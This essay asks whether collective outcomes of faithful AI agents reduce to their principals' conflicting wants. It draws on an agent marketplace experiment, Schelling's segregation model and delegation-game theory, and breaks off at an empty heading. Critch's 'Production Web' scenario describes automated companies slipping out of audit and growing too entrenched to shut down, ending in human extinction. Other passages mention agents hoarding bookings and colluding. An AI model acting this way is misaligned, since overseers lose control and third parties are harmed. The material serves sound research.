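# Whether the collective results of faithful AI agents reduce to conflict among the people they serve

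## Faithful agents, their principals and the two views

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting through its tools and observing the result. Most agents work for somebody. When agents that work for different people interact, they can together produce something that none of those people asked for, such as a price, a shortage or a new way of doing business. Researchers disagree about how to understand such a result when every agent has honestly done its best for the person it serves. Some think it comes only from those people's competing wants, with agents as a new means of pursuing them. Others think that a large, fast and competitive population of agents develops in a direction that nobody's wants explain.

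An agent's *principal* is the person or body it acts for, such as a shopper, a company or a government. The word comes from economics, law and political science. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a principal-agent problem arises in those fields when someone delegates authority to an agent whose actions may not reflect her interests. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add that the principal is ultimately accountable for what the agent does.

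### Two people and a folding bike

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides a small example. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, opened a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each employee's agent then had a budget of $100 and closed deals without consulting the employee, who was its principal. An employee called Rowan wanted a bike and asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. Another, Celine, had a ten-year-old folding bike that needed work. Celine's agent suggested $75. Rowan's agent pointed to the tires and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent countered with $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

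The agents made 186 deals in that market, worth a little over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions on paper. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model as agent. The weaker model sold Celine's bike for $38. Across items that sold at least twice, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. The people with weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage, and participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

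No agent had instructions to make people with weak agents worse off than people with strong ones, though the researchers assigned the models, so the gap did not arise naturally. An *emergent outcome* is a result of many agents interacting that was in no single agent's instructions. It need not be bad; the going rate for a used snowboard would also count.

### Trying, succeeding and doing good

A *faithful* agent tries to do what its principal wants. This definition follows the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do" (*Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, 2018). In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name *intent alignment* for the same property.

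Christiano's definition depends on what A is trying to do. Suppose A buys H apples, believing that H likes them, when H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned, because A is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. One agent in Anthropic's market did something similar when it bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the principal already owned. An aligned agent can also misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. It can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which matters a good deal once agents start making other agents. More knowledge or skill would make an agent a better assistant, but it wouldn't make the agent more aligned.

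The difference between $38 and $65 for the same bike looks like a difference in competence, and there is no sign that the weaker agent tried less hard for Celine. A principal could therefore do badly even with a fully faithful agent. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or for how much, once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

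An agent can also be faithful without being good for everyone. One participant told Claude to negotiate hard and start with lowball offers. Another wanted above all to seem nice to coworkers. A faithful agent for the first tries to gain money at the second's expense, and Christiano's definition allows this because it puts no condition on what H wants.

Other researchers use "aligned" in a more demanding sense, which causes confusion. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, some set in a consultancy and some in a software team. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at keeping to the ethical specifications that their models had learned in training. The transcripts suggest that agents with a narrow piece of the job overlooked ethical constraints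 on the whole, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. The teams were less aligned by the paper's measure, but whether they were also less faithful depends on the principal, since a client who cared only about the business goal might have found them more faithful.

It is also a mistake to judge faithfulness by results. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann (2026), of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that if nobody fixes the relevant intention in advance, people can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended, and "misalignment" becomes a name for whatever went wrong. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later did severe harm, a test based on consequences would count the system as misaligned in hindsight, however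 well it had served the people who used it. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what someone could have known at the time. The same rule has to apply to the collective outcomes of faithful agents, because anyone who treats every bad outcome as proof that some agent was unfaithful has ruled out in advance the case in dispute, where faithful agents together produce a bad outcome.

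Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, and finds "what H wants" even harder to pin down than "trying". One also cannot infer an agent's motives from the objective its makers trained it on. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that humans aim at reproductive fitness.

### How far agents already act for different principals

Such dealings are still at an early stage. Reid and colleagues concluded from talks with companies in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design, although different employees' agents may meet in shared documents and calendars, and consumers' agents are beginning to appear as "users" of customer services. Businesses have gone further in purchasing, where agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans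 Can’t* (2026). Retailers are warier. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that they restrict agents to different degrees, with Amazon blocking outside agents altogether. Protocols now let agents of different organisations exchange proposals and trade, but *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) points out that they do not settle the commercial terms or who has authority to agree to those terms.

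### The Production Web

In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published a story that carries the same kind of dealing much further. It appeared in a post on the forum LessWrong, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch wanted to show how a multipolar world, in which many powerful AI systems serve different principals, could end in human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause.

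The story opens with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms turn it into "management assistant" software, which studies a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff and handle conflicts between colleagues without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. No law requires companies to use it, but those that hold back fall behind.

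The most automated companies can finish work faster, handle more deals and negotiate more creatively. Over time, those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin trading with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a small economy, the "production web", which can run without input from any outside company. One member then develops an engineering version of the software, which can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

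Up to this point nearly everyone gains, because goods and services are plentiful and cheap. But people lose sight of the process. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators no longer have a paper trail to audit. The courts can do little, because antitrust policy relies on consumer welfare and consumers are doing very well. Board members, worried and overwhelmed, can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs to shut down. As the companies keep producing, they gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

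No system openly defies its board at any step, but the text is ambiguous about whether the systems are faithful. Critch writes that each company's objective could loosely be described as maximizing production, while the true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that training had tuned for productive business practices. This can be read as describing software faithful to boards that wanted above all to stay competitive, or software whose goals never quite matched the boards' goals. The debate that followed the post was largely about that difference.

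Critch tells the story four times. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs to software before managers do. In the third, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the web's business and boom, and stricter countries either follow them or fall behind. The fourth begins with an invented digital currency and software organisations that trade in it, and in its second year self-multiplying factories spread across the Earth. All four versions end the same way. Critch calls what they share a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a social process that persists whichever agents carry it out. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the Production Web, the process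 is competitive pressure to produce. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that market roles such as producer and consumer account for such outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms does.

Critch wrote all four endings, so their agreement is no evidence about real economies, but the versions do clarify what sort of claim is at issue.

### The two views

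Critch presents the two kinds of explanation as compatible. One is that many agents each did a share of the damage, and the other is that competitive pressure gradually pushed humans out. Critch compares them to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the same human body. The dispute begins when someone claims that one description leaves nothing for the other to explain, or that it leaves out something essential.

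In its strongest form, the *conflict view* holds that if every agent tries to do what its principal wants, then whatever the agents bring about together traces back to the principals' wants, beliefs and bargaining power, with no further aim involved. On this view, a result that all the principals hate is a failure to reach agreement, the kind people have always been capable of, and faithful agents would warn them of it and help them negotiate a way out.

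According to the *autonomy view*, agents, firms and practices that compete better tend to spread, whatever their principals would have preferred. When there are enough of them acting quickly enough, this sorting pushes the whole population toward particular ends. The push is goal-like because it leads to the same outcome from different starting points and recovers when someone disturbs it. The principals' wills may then explain who took each step, but not the overall outcome.

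Both camps can accept that faithful agents may produce a catastrophe. They can also accept Großmann's thesis that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts need not add up to an aligned whole, and Anthropic's remark, which Großmann quotes, that coordination does not arise naturally from aligning individual systems. They disagree about what remains to be done once each agent is faithful.

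If the conflict view is right, the remaining problem is the old one of getting people to agree through treaties, laws and bargaining, though with better advisers than anyone has had before. If the autonomy view is right, there is a further problem. Principals could sincerely want the same thing, and their agents could sincerely try to deliver it, yet the result could still drift away from them unless somebody also changes the conditions under which the agents compete. Critch lists giving every agent strong preferences against the marginalization of humans as the natural remedy if the problem is explained agent by agent, and easing competitive pressure as the natural remedy if it is explained by competition. He argues for both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a passage that Großmann quotes, wants all AI development halted until someone has solved the alignment problem. If solving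 it means making each system faithful to its principal, the conflict view would allow development to resume at that point and leave the remaining disputes to diplomacy, while the autonomy view implies that resuming then would be too early.

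## What it means to say that an outcome reduces to people's wills

To say that a collective outcome reduces to people's wills could mean any of four things. *Determination*, the weakest, is the claim that only one outcome is possible given everything that every person wants and does. *Explanation* is the claim that people's wants best explain why the outcome occurred. *Expression* is the claim that some person or coalition wanted the outcome itself. *Remedy* is the claim that the outcome would go away if people settled their disagreement.

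People can easily argue for one of these claims and then rely on another. For example, the fact that a housing market contains only buyers, sellers and houses is a reason to accept determination, but it does not show that any buyer or seller wanted the resulting prices, or that prices would fall if buyers and sellers all got on better.

### Schelling's checkerboard

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) worked out by hand a case in which determination holds but expression fails. He placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving 70 squares empty. The counters represent people from two groups, and a person's neighbours are those on the eight surrounding squares. Everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be from their own group. A discontented person moves to the nearest empty square that meets this demand,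 and the moves continue until everyone is content.

At the start, people in one group had on average 53 percent of their neighbours from their own group, and people in the other had 46 percent. Forty-three of the 138 people were discontented. By the end, the averages had risen to about 83 and 80 percent, and the number of people with no neighbours from the other group had risen from 13 to 54.

Nobody had asked for that much separation. Everyone would also have been satisfied if the two kinds had alternated like the squares of a chessboard, where a person in the middle would have had four neighbours of their own kind at the corners and four of the other kind along the sides.

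Mixed patterns like this one are fragile, however. Suppose one of the four like neighbours leaves and the square stays empty. The person now has three like neighbours out of seven, or 43 percent, and moves too. That move takes a like neighbour away from others of the same kind, and may upset people of the other kind at the new address. Each move makes further moves more likely, and nearly all of them are toward places where the mover's own kind is already numerous. A person who demanded only a third could have lost two like neighbours and stayed, with two out of six.

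In Schelling's trials, when people demanded that about a third of their neighbours be like them, they ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When they demanded half, the ratio was above four to one. What people want therefore does much to explain why one board separates sharply and another hardly at all, even though the outcome doesn't express what they want.

Determination also holds, but only if it covers what people do as well as what they want. Schelling replayed the same starting board with the same demands, but worked from the upper left corner instead of from the centre outwards. About two-thirds of the people ended up with no neighbour from the other group, compared with about 40 percent before. People wanted the same things in both runs, so their wants could fix the result only together with the starting positions, the rule for moving and the order of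 moves.

This kind of account is often called an *invisible-hand explanation*, after Adam Smith's phrase. It derives an orderly result from the actions of people who were each aiming at something else. Schelling warned against taking the phrase to mean that people wanted the result deep down. A depression does not reflect a general desire for lower incomes. He wrote, "'Freedom of choice' is sometimes nothing more than the lack of enforceable contract." People who would never donate money to the government, for example, may still vote for compulsory taxes, because someone choosing alone can affect only their own position within the overall result.

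In real cities, the gap between wants and results may be narrower than on Schelling's board. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* reports that all major racial and ethnic groups hold preferences at least as strong as the relatively mild ones Schelling considered. Some residents of a divided city may therefore want much of the division they live with. A map alone can't show whether they do, because very different motives can produce similar maps. In another of Schelling's trials, for example, people wanted three neighbours of their own kind and did not care how many of the other kind lived nearby. They ended up with just over 75 percent like neighbours, and 38 percent had no unlike neighbour.

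Segregation can also illustrate how expression may hold while remedy fails. If one group excludes the other by law, the division is exactly what a coalition wanted. Years later, the law may be gone and both groups may be happy in mixed neighbourhoods as long as they are not a tiny minority. Schelling pointed out that complete separation is still stable under such preferences, because anyone who moved alone into the other group's area would be a tiny minority there. Nobody goes first, so the division remains after the disagreement has ended. He suspected that, similarly, removing income differences might not undo the segregation they had started.

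The two groups might still agree to move together, as a defender of remedy could answer. But that would require a joint plan that people carry out, which is more than just ending the quarrel.

### Methodological individualism

Philosophers of social science have long argued over whether what determines a social outcome also explains it. According to Jeroen Van Bouwel, the argument was especially lively around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s. One side defends *methodological individualism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* describes as the claim that one must explain social phenomena by showing how they result from individual actions, and explain those actions by what was in the actors' minds.

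The standard statement comes from J. W. N. Watkins in the 1950s. He started from the principle that individual people are the ultimate constituents of the social world. For Watkins, explaining inflation by full employment was only a halfway explanation. A rock-bottom explanation would derive the inflation from facts about individuals, including their dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations with one another. Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, replied that Watkins's starting principle is a truism. This is a serious objection if the truism is supposed to support the rest. The fact that societies consist of people is a reason to believe that facts about individuals determine social outcomes, but the demand for rock-bottom explanations is a claim about what counts as a good explanation, and it needs a separate argument.

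One such argument is that an explanation improves simply by getting closer to the details of how something came about. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit 1992) attributes this view to the political theorist Jon Elster and challenges it with the example of a sealed glass vessel that cracks when someone heats the water inside. A very detailed explanation would follow the molecule that struck a weak spot in the glass. A coarser one is that the water was boiling. The boiling made it practically certain that some molecule would hit hard enough, though it did not itself hit the glass. Jackson and Pettit call this a *program explanation*, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen in a machine without itself moving any electrons.

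Both explanations of the cracked glass are correct. The path of the molecule fully explains this particular break, but anyone who wants to stop glasses from breaking needs to know about the boiling, because if that one molecule had been diverted, another would have cracked the glass.

Opponents of individualism, usually called holists, do not all defend the same thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes two: that social science cannot do without explanations in terms of social wholes, and that such explanations sometimes need no backing at the level of individuals. The autonomy view requires only something like the first. It is consistent with every step in the Production Web having been somebody's decision, and with a complete history listing all of those decisions.

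### Outcomes that many different wants would produce

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, tried to separate the cases that suit individualists from those that suit holists. They accept that political phenomena result from individuals' attitudes and behaviour, but argue that a social regularity requires a higher-level explanation if it is robust to changes in the underlying individual facts.

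The reasoning rests on the idea that an explanation should identify what made the difference, which is tested by asking what would have happened without it. In a divided town, the exact mix of neighbours that each resident wants can be written as a list, W. Together with the starting positions and the moves, W determined the division. But if W had been slightly different, with one resident wanting 55 percent instead of 50 and another being a little more tolerant, the town would still have divided. The division therefore did not depend on W in particular.

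It did depend on P, a property that all these nearby lists share: most residents leave when their own kind falls below about half of their neighbours. If P had been false, and people had been content with a third, the division would have been slight. W was just one of many ways for P to be true. Philosophers call a property like P *multiply realisable* because many different arrangements of the underlying facts would produce it. When an outcome would occur under many different sets of individual wants, the pattern they share explains it better than the particular wants do. But if a small change in the individuals would have changed the outcome, the individual facts explain it better.

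Anthropic's classified-ads market produced an outcome of each type. The price of Celine's folding bike depended on what she and Rowan each wanted, and a keener buyer might have paid more. People with stronger models did better across many items and many pairs of people, so it would be odd to explain their advantage by what any of them wanted. But this was one small market, and nobody has checked how far the advantage persists when people's wants are very different.

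An individualist has a good reply, which is that P is still a fact about what individuals want, although a less specific one than W. Watkins asked for an explanation in terms of people's dispositions, beliefs and resources, and "most people leave when they fall below half" meets that description. On this reply, List and Spiekermann have shown that social explanations should leave out irrelevant detail, which an individualist can accept. Tobias Hansson Wahlberg makes a more technical objection. He argues that the holists' argument presupposes that each particular social thing is identical with particular things at the level of individuals, and he denies that the predicates of social science are multiply realised in that sense.

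The reply is much weaker if the outcome persists even when people want a different *kind* of thing. Later work on Schelling's model provides some evidence that it does. Pancs and Vriend (2003) found that segregation results even if everyone strictly prefers perfect integration, provided that each person keeps making the best available move given where the others are. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, went further and simulated people who all want to be in the minority. They put 498 agents of three equally common types on a 35-by-35 grid that wraps around at the edges. An agent is content only if its own type makes up less than a third of those it can see; otherwise it moves a few squares in a random direction.

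The result depended on how far the agents could see. If they could see fewer than about 4.5 squares, only very small clusters formed and soon dissolved. With a wider view, the agents formed larger and larger single-type clusters, although each was trying to avoid this. When every agent could see nearly the whole grid, the segregation shrank and finally disappeared. Muldoon and colleagues concluded that segregation can arise from a wide variety of motives, which is close to what List and Spiekermann need for their argument. In these runs, changing how far the agents could see would have done more to prevent segregation than changing their attitudes from wanting company to wanting to be outnumbered.

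The pattern does not appear under every motive, though. Muldoon and colleagues describe Schelling's residents as wanting 30 percent like neighbours, but in the 1971 paper a demand of about a third produced only slight separation. Schelling also tried people who wanted some neighbours of each kind, with both a lower and an upper limit on their own. Members of the minority then tended to spread out in lines instead of clustering, and patches of empty squares opened up between settled areas. An individualist can add that seeking company and misjudging where one will be outnumbered are different mechanisms, so two similar maps may have different explanations, each in terms of individuals.

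Ylikoski, in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms*, calls the controversy over methodological individualism "notoriously unfruitful" and blames assumptions about explanation that both sides share. He proposes looking for causal mechanisms instead. For the question about AI agents, we can investigate whether the outcome would change if people's wants did. That matters far more than whether an explanation that mentions both their wants and the range of their vision counts as individualist.

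### Whether faithful agents leave determination intact

The people Schelling describes make their own moves, whereas a principal who uses an AI agent gives it instructions and the agent makes the moves. It is therefore less clear that the principals' wants and actions determine the outcome.

In Anthropic's market, Celine wanted the same thing whichever model acted for her, yet the price of her bike changed with the model. This difference was consistent with the average, though a single case could be luck, and the sellers had not chosen their models. If determination means that the principals' wants and instructions fix the result, this market is evidence against it.

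An agent's training also affects how it fills in what its principal left unsaid. Christiano's apple-buying assistant has to guess what its principal wants, and if it is a language model, much of that guess comes from training the principal had no part in. When thousands of principals use the same model, their agents are likely to make many of the same guesses and the same mistakes. Muldoon and colleagues traced the segregation in their simulations to the similar information available to agents of the same type. Their agents were far simpler than language models and only moved around a grid, but the result is a reason to look at what agents have in common as well as at what each of them is trying to do. Speed may also matter, since faster agents move first. On Schelling's board, a different order of moves changed how isolated people were, even though what they wanted stayed the same.

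One way to rescue determination is to count more people, including the engineers who chose the training data, the executives who decided to release the model, and the customers who decided to use it. Watkins's principle already included resources among the relevant facts about individuals, and a good model is a resource. Philosophers have similarly argued over whether material things, as well as people, help to fix social facts. In *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, Guala defends the individualist position by arguing that the challenge to it depends on an inflated notion of a social fact. A defender of the conflict view might likewise say that data centres and trained networks are part of the circumstances in which people act, as roads and telephones are.

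With this broader base, determination is probably true of AI agents, apart from the element of chance in how language models generate text, but it is a much less interesting claim. The engineers who trained Celine's agent were not parties to the sale of her bike, so their influence on the price is hardly a conflict between her and Rowan. The conflict view allows for differences in bargaining power, and a stronger model can count as one. Shared mistakes are harder to fit into this view, because if thousands of agents misjudge the same thing at once, the result need not serve any principal's wants or reflect any principal's strength.

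### The claims in dispute

The two views can therefore agree on determination in its broad form. They can also agree on expression, because the conflict view already allows for results that every principal hates, so their dispute is about explanation and remedy.

On explanation, the conflict view and the autonomy view differ over whether the outcome would survive a change in what principals want. Replacing the agents is a weaker test than changing the wants, so Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, which persist whichever agents carry them out, may still depend on what people want. Critch's group walking to a restaurant would carry on without any one member, but it would stop if everyone lost their appetite. The Production Web might likewise carry on with any set of companies and still depend on nearly all their owners wanting to stay ahead of their rivals. In that case the owners' wants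 would explain it well enough to support the conflict view. Supporting the autonomy view would require showing that the web would form even if most owners wanted something else, for instance because the few companies whose owners did want to stay ahead would grow until they dominated the economy.

Advocates of the autonomy view call for changes to the conditions under which agents compete. Advocates of the conflict view can reply that the purpose of an agreement among principals would be to make such changes. The dispute about remedy then narrows to whether principals who had reached such an agreement could carry it out before competitors outside it overtook them.

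## Conflicting wants and failures to coordinate

If two people's agents both try to book the last table at a restaurant, only one can succeed. Both diners want the same table, and no agreement could have seated them both. The problem would be different if every diner's agent booked a table at every restaurant in town to keep its principal's options open, then later cancelled all but one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an AI assistant could easily do this within minutes. If all of them did, the restaurants would have no tables to offer even though many tables would stand empty, and every diner would be better off if each agent made only one booking.

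Economists call an outcome *Pareto-efficient* if no alternative would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Giving the last table to one of two diners is efficient in this sense. The mass booking is a *coordination failure*, a result worse for every party than another they could have reached together. The conflict view easily explains who got the last table, because one of the principals wanted that result. The mass booking is less obviously a conflict between people.

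### Whether a coordination failure is a human conflict

Hammond and colleagues would call it one. They apply the word "conflict" to any inefficient outcome among agents whose goals differ without being completely opposed. This covers wars and lawsuits, but also the exhaustion of a shared natural resource. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, defines *costly conflict* in nearly the same way, as an outcome that all the agents involved would have exchanged for some other one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.)

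War is a good reason to use the word "conflict" even for results that everyone would trade away, because many wars are results of that kind. Two countries that fight and then sign a peace treaty could in principle have signed the same treaty beforehand, without losing lives and money to the war. Clifton, building on the political scientist James Fearon, explains why rational leaders might fight anyway. Each side may be hiding how strong or determined it is, they may be unable to make binding promises, or they may have already committed themselves to incompatible demands.

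The *prisoner's dilemma* is the textbook example of what can go wrong when people can't make binding promises. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The players' wants are part of the cause of mutual defection, because players who cared as much about each other's payoff as about their own would normally cooperate. A defender of the conflict view can fairly attribute the bad result to a clash of interests, even though neither player wanted it.

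But people who want exactly the same thing can fail in much the same way. Hammond and colleagues call this *miscoordination* and treat it separately from conflict. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. Pairs of models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes with this training, compared with 2 of 40 without it. The models' goals did not conflict, and an agreement between them would only have needed to specify a side of the road.

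Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that others often use "conflict" more narrowly. In everyday speech, someone in a conflict is usually trying to get something that someone else wants to keep, and no diner was trying to leave the town's tables empty. Both usages are reasonable, but after choosing one, we still wouldn't know how much of a particular loss comes from incompatible wants and how much from failing to act on compatible ones.

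### Two cars and two roads

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a way to measure this. A *delegation game* is a game that agents play and whose results matter to their principals, so each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. In the paper's model, each principal has one agent, and only the agents make moves.

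In their main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). Route A is worth 6 and route B is worth 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion takes off 3 on A or 2 on B. The original passengers don't want quite what their cars want. Suppose instead that each car values every outcome exactly as its passenger does. The payoffs to the first and second passenger are then:

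| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the other car is there too, and 6 rather than 0 if the other car is at the beach. So both take the Autobahn, and both passengers get 3. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

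The highest average payoff is 4, which the passengers get when the cars use different roads. On a single day, the passenger at the beach would object, because they get 2 instead of 3. But if the cars take turns, each passenger gets 6 on one day and 2 on the next, or 4 on average, and both prefer that to getting 3 every day. Ideally both would get 6, but only one passenger at a time can have the Autobahn to themselves.

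The passengers therefore end up 3 points short of their ideal. Incompatible wants account for two of those points, which no agreement could recover, and failed coordination accounts for the third.

If the passengers stopped being selfish, they would recover only a fifth of the third point unless their cars could also coordinate. Suppose both passengers cared only about the average payoff, but their identical cars still had to choose independently, with no way to decide which should go where. The best each car could do is take the Autobahn with a probability of 80 percent, which gives an average of 3.2. The cars would need something like a timetable to recover the rest of the point. If the passengers were selfish, something would also have to make the cars keep to the timetable, because a car whose turn it was to take the beachfront would get 3 instead of 2 by joining the other on the Autobahn.

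### The four measures

Sourbut and colleagues describe any delegation game with four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

*Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, and is the nearest thing in the model to faithfulness. Multiplying all of someone's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change their preferences, so the measure puts payoffs on a standard scale before comparing them. It is 1 if the agent's and principal's preferences are the same and 0 if they are exactly opposite.

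*Individual capability* is how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do. It ranges from 0 for the agent's worst available move to 1 for its best, in proportion to the payoff. A car that took the beachfront while the other was on the Autobahn would score 0, and one that tossed a coin would score one half.

*Collective alignment* compares the agents with one another. It is based on how far each agent's preferences are from those of an imaginary agent that cares only about everyone's average payoff, with more weight on agents with more at stake. It equals 1 only if all the agents want the same thing. With the scale Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, the two cars score about 0.35.

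*Collective capability* is how much the agents gain by working together. It is based on the gap between the best achievable average payoff and the average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. This gap is a version of the *price of anarchy*, which economists and computer scientists more often express as a ratio. In the car game, the two averages are 4 and 3, so the gap is 1 and the ratio is 4/3. If both cars take the Autobahn, they recover none of the gap and their collective capability is 0. If they take turns, they recover all of it and their collective capability is 1. The measure does not depend on whether they coordinate through contracts, conversation or social norms.

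Researchers have begun to apply the price of anarchy to markets of AI models. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) tests theoretical limits on welfare loss in auctions among language models, and deliberately searches for bad equilibria. In that search, each bidder picks the response that lowers total welfare most, among those that give it at least 95 percent of its best possible surplus.

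The four measures can take any combination of values. Even if every agent is perfectly aligned and competent, their collective capability can be high or low.

### How much faithful agents can lose

In their Lemma 2, Sourbut and colleagues construct a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents are perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, yet the only equilibrium is for both to defect. The loss can be arbitrarily close to the full range between the worst and the ideal payoffs. If that range runs from 0 to 1, for example, both principals could get 0.99 if their agents cooperated, but end up with 0.01 because both defect.

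Agents with nearly identical interests can fail in this way too, as Lemma 4 shows using a game called the *traveller's dilemma*. In one version, two travellers each claim between 1 and 99 dollars for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, with 2 dollars extra for whoever made it and 1 dollar less for the other. If both claim 99, both get 99. But if one claims 99, the other does better by claiming 98 and collecting 100. Then 97 is the better answer to 98, and so on down to 1 dollar each, which is the only equilibrium. The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 3 dollars, so they agree almost completely about which outcomes are good, yet each gets 1 dollar instead of 99. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the whole range.

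Even small mistakes can lead to very bad outcomes. In another game from the same paper, two agents could each get 1, but they are stuck close to the worst possible outcome, where each gets a tiny amount and could get only slightly more by changing its choice alone. Each agent still counts as nearly perfectly capable, because it gets nearly everything it could given the other's choice.

These constructed examples show that such outcomes can occur, but not how often they do. The two lemmas also depend on the agents playing the equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues remark that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents with better means of cooperating would not be in one. Whether faithful agents would have such means, and could avoid the losses by bargaining, is a separate question.

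### The theorem

Theorem 1 combines the measures into an upper limit on how much the principals can lose. With capital letters for the principals' payoffs and small letters for the agents', it reads:

Wmax − W ≤ (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r [(w₀ − wε) + (1 − CC)(wmax − w₀)] + R

The left side is the principals' *welfare regret*, the gap between the best average payoff they could have had (Wmax) and the one they get (W).

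The first term on the right is the loss from unfaithful agents. For each agent, it multiplies the shortfall in individual alignment (1 − IAᵢ) by the strength of its principal's preferences (Mᵢ). Here n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences.

Inside the square brackets, w₀ − wε is the loss from incompetence, the difference between the worst equilibrium of flawless agents and the worst outcome that agents as fallible as these could settle into. The next term, (1 − CC)(wmax − w₀), is the price of anarchy multiplied by the share of it the agents fail to recover, where CC is their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'.

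The remainder, R, is about fairness. Two faithful agents could agree to a deal that gives one principal's interests far more weight than the other's, while Wmax weights them differently. R disappears if the agents give the principals the same relative weights as W does, or if all the agents have the same goal.

If every agent is perfectly faithful and competent, the alignment and incompetence terms are both zero, which leaves r(1 − CC)(wmax − w₀) + R. In the car game r is 1 and R is 0, so with no cooperation the limit is (1 − 0)(4 − 3) = 1, exactly the point the passengers lose. The theorem does not cover the two points lost to incompatible wants, because it starts from the best achievable outcome rather than the ideal. A separate result limits the gap between those two outcomes in terms of collective alignment. For the cars that limit is about 2.8, and the actual gap is 2.

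Welfare regret is not quite the same as coordination failure, however. Suppose the first car always gets the Autobahn and the second always takes the beachfront. The average is 4, so regret is zero and the cars count as cooperating perfectly. But the second passenger gets 2 every day, less than the 3 they would get with no cooperation at all. The average is the same whether one side always wins or the two take turns, so identifying a loss as a coordination failure also requires checking that everybody would gain from undoing it.

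It also matters who counts as a party. If two sellers' agents undercut each other, the sellers have failed to coordinate on a high price, and their customers benefit. Hammond and colleagues use the term *collusion* for the opposite case, in which agents cooperate at a third party's expense.

Sourbut and colleagues tested these limits on randomly generated games. The principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures, and alignment made more difference than capability in games with about ten outcomes, where coordinating is easy. The limits were looser in larger games. The researchers also tried to estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes, which was much easier for alignment than for capability. This makes the theorem hard to apply to a real market. If the agents there never cooperate, nobody observes what they could have achieved together, and the price of anarchy has to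 be guessed.

### Conflicts that principals would not have endorsed

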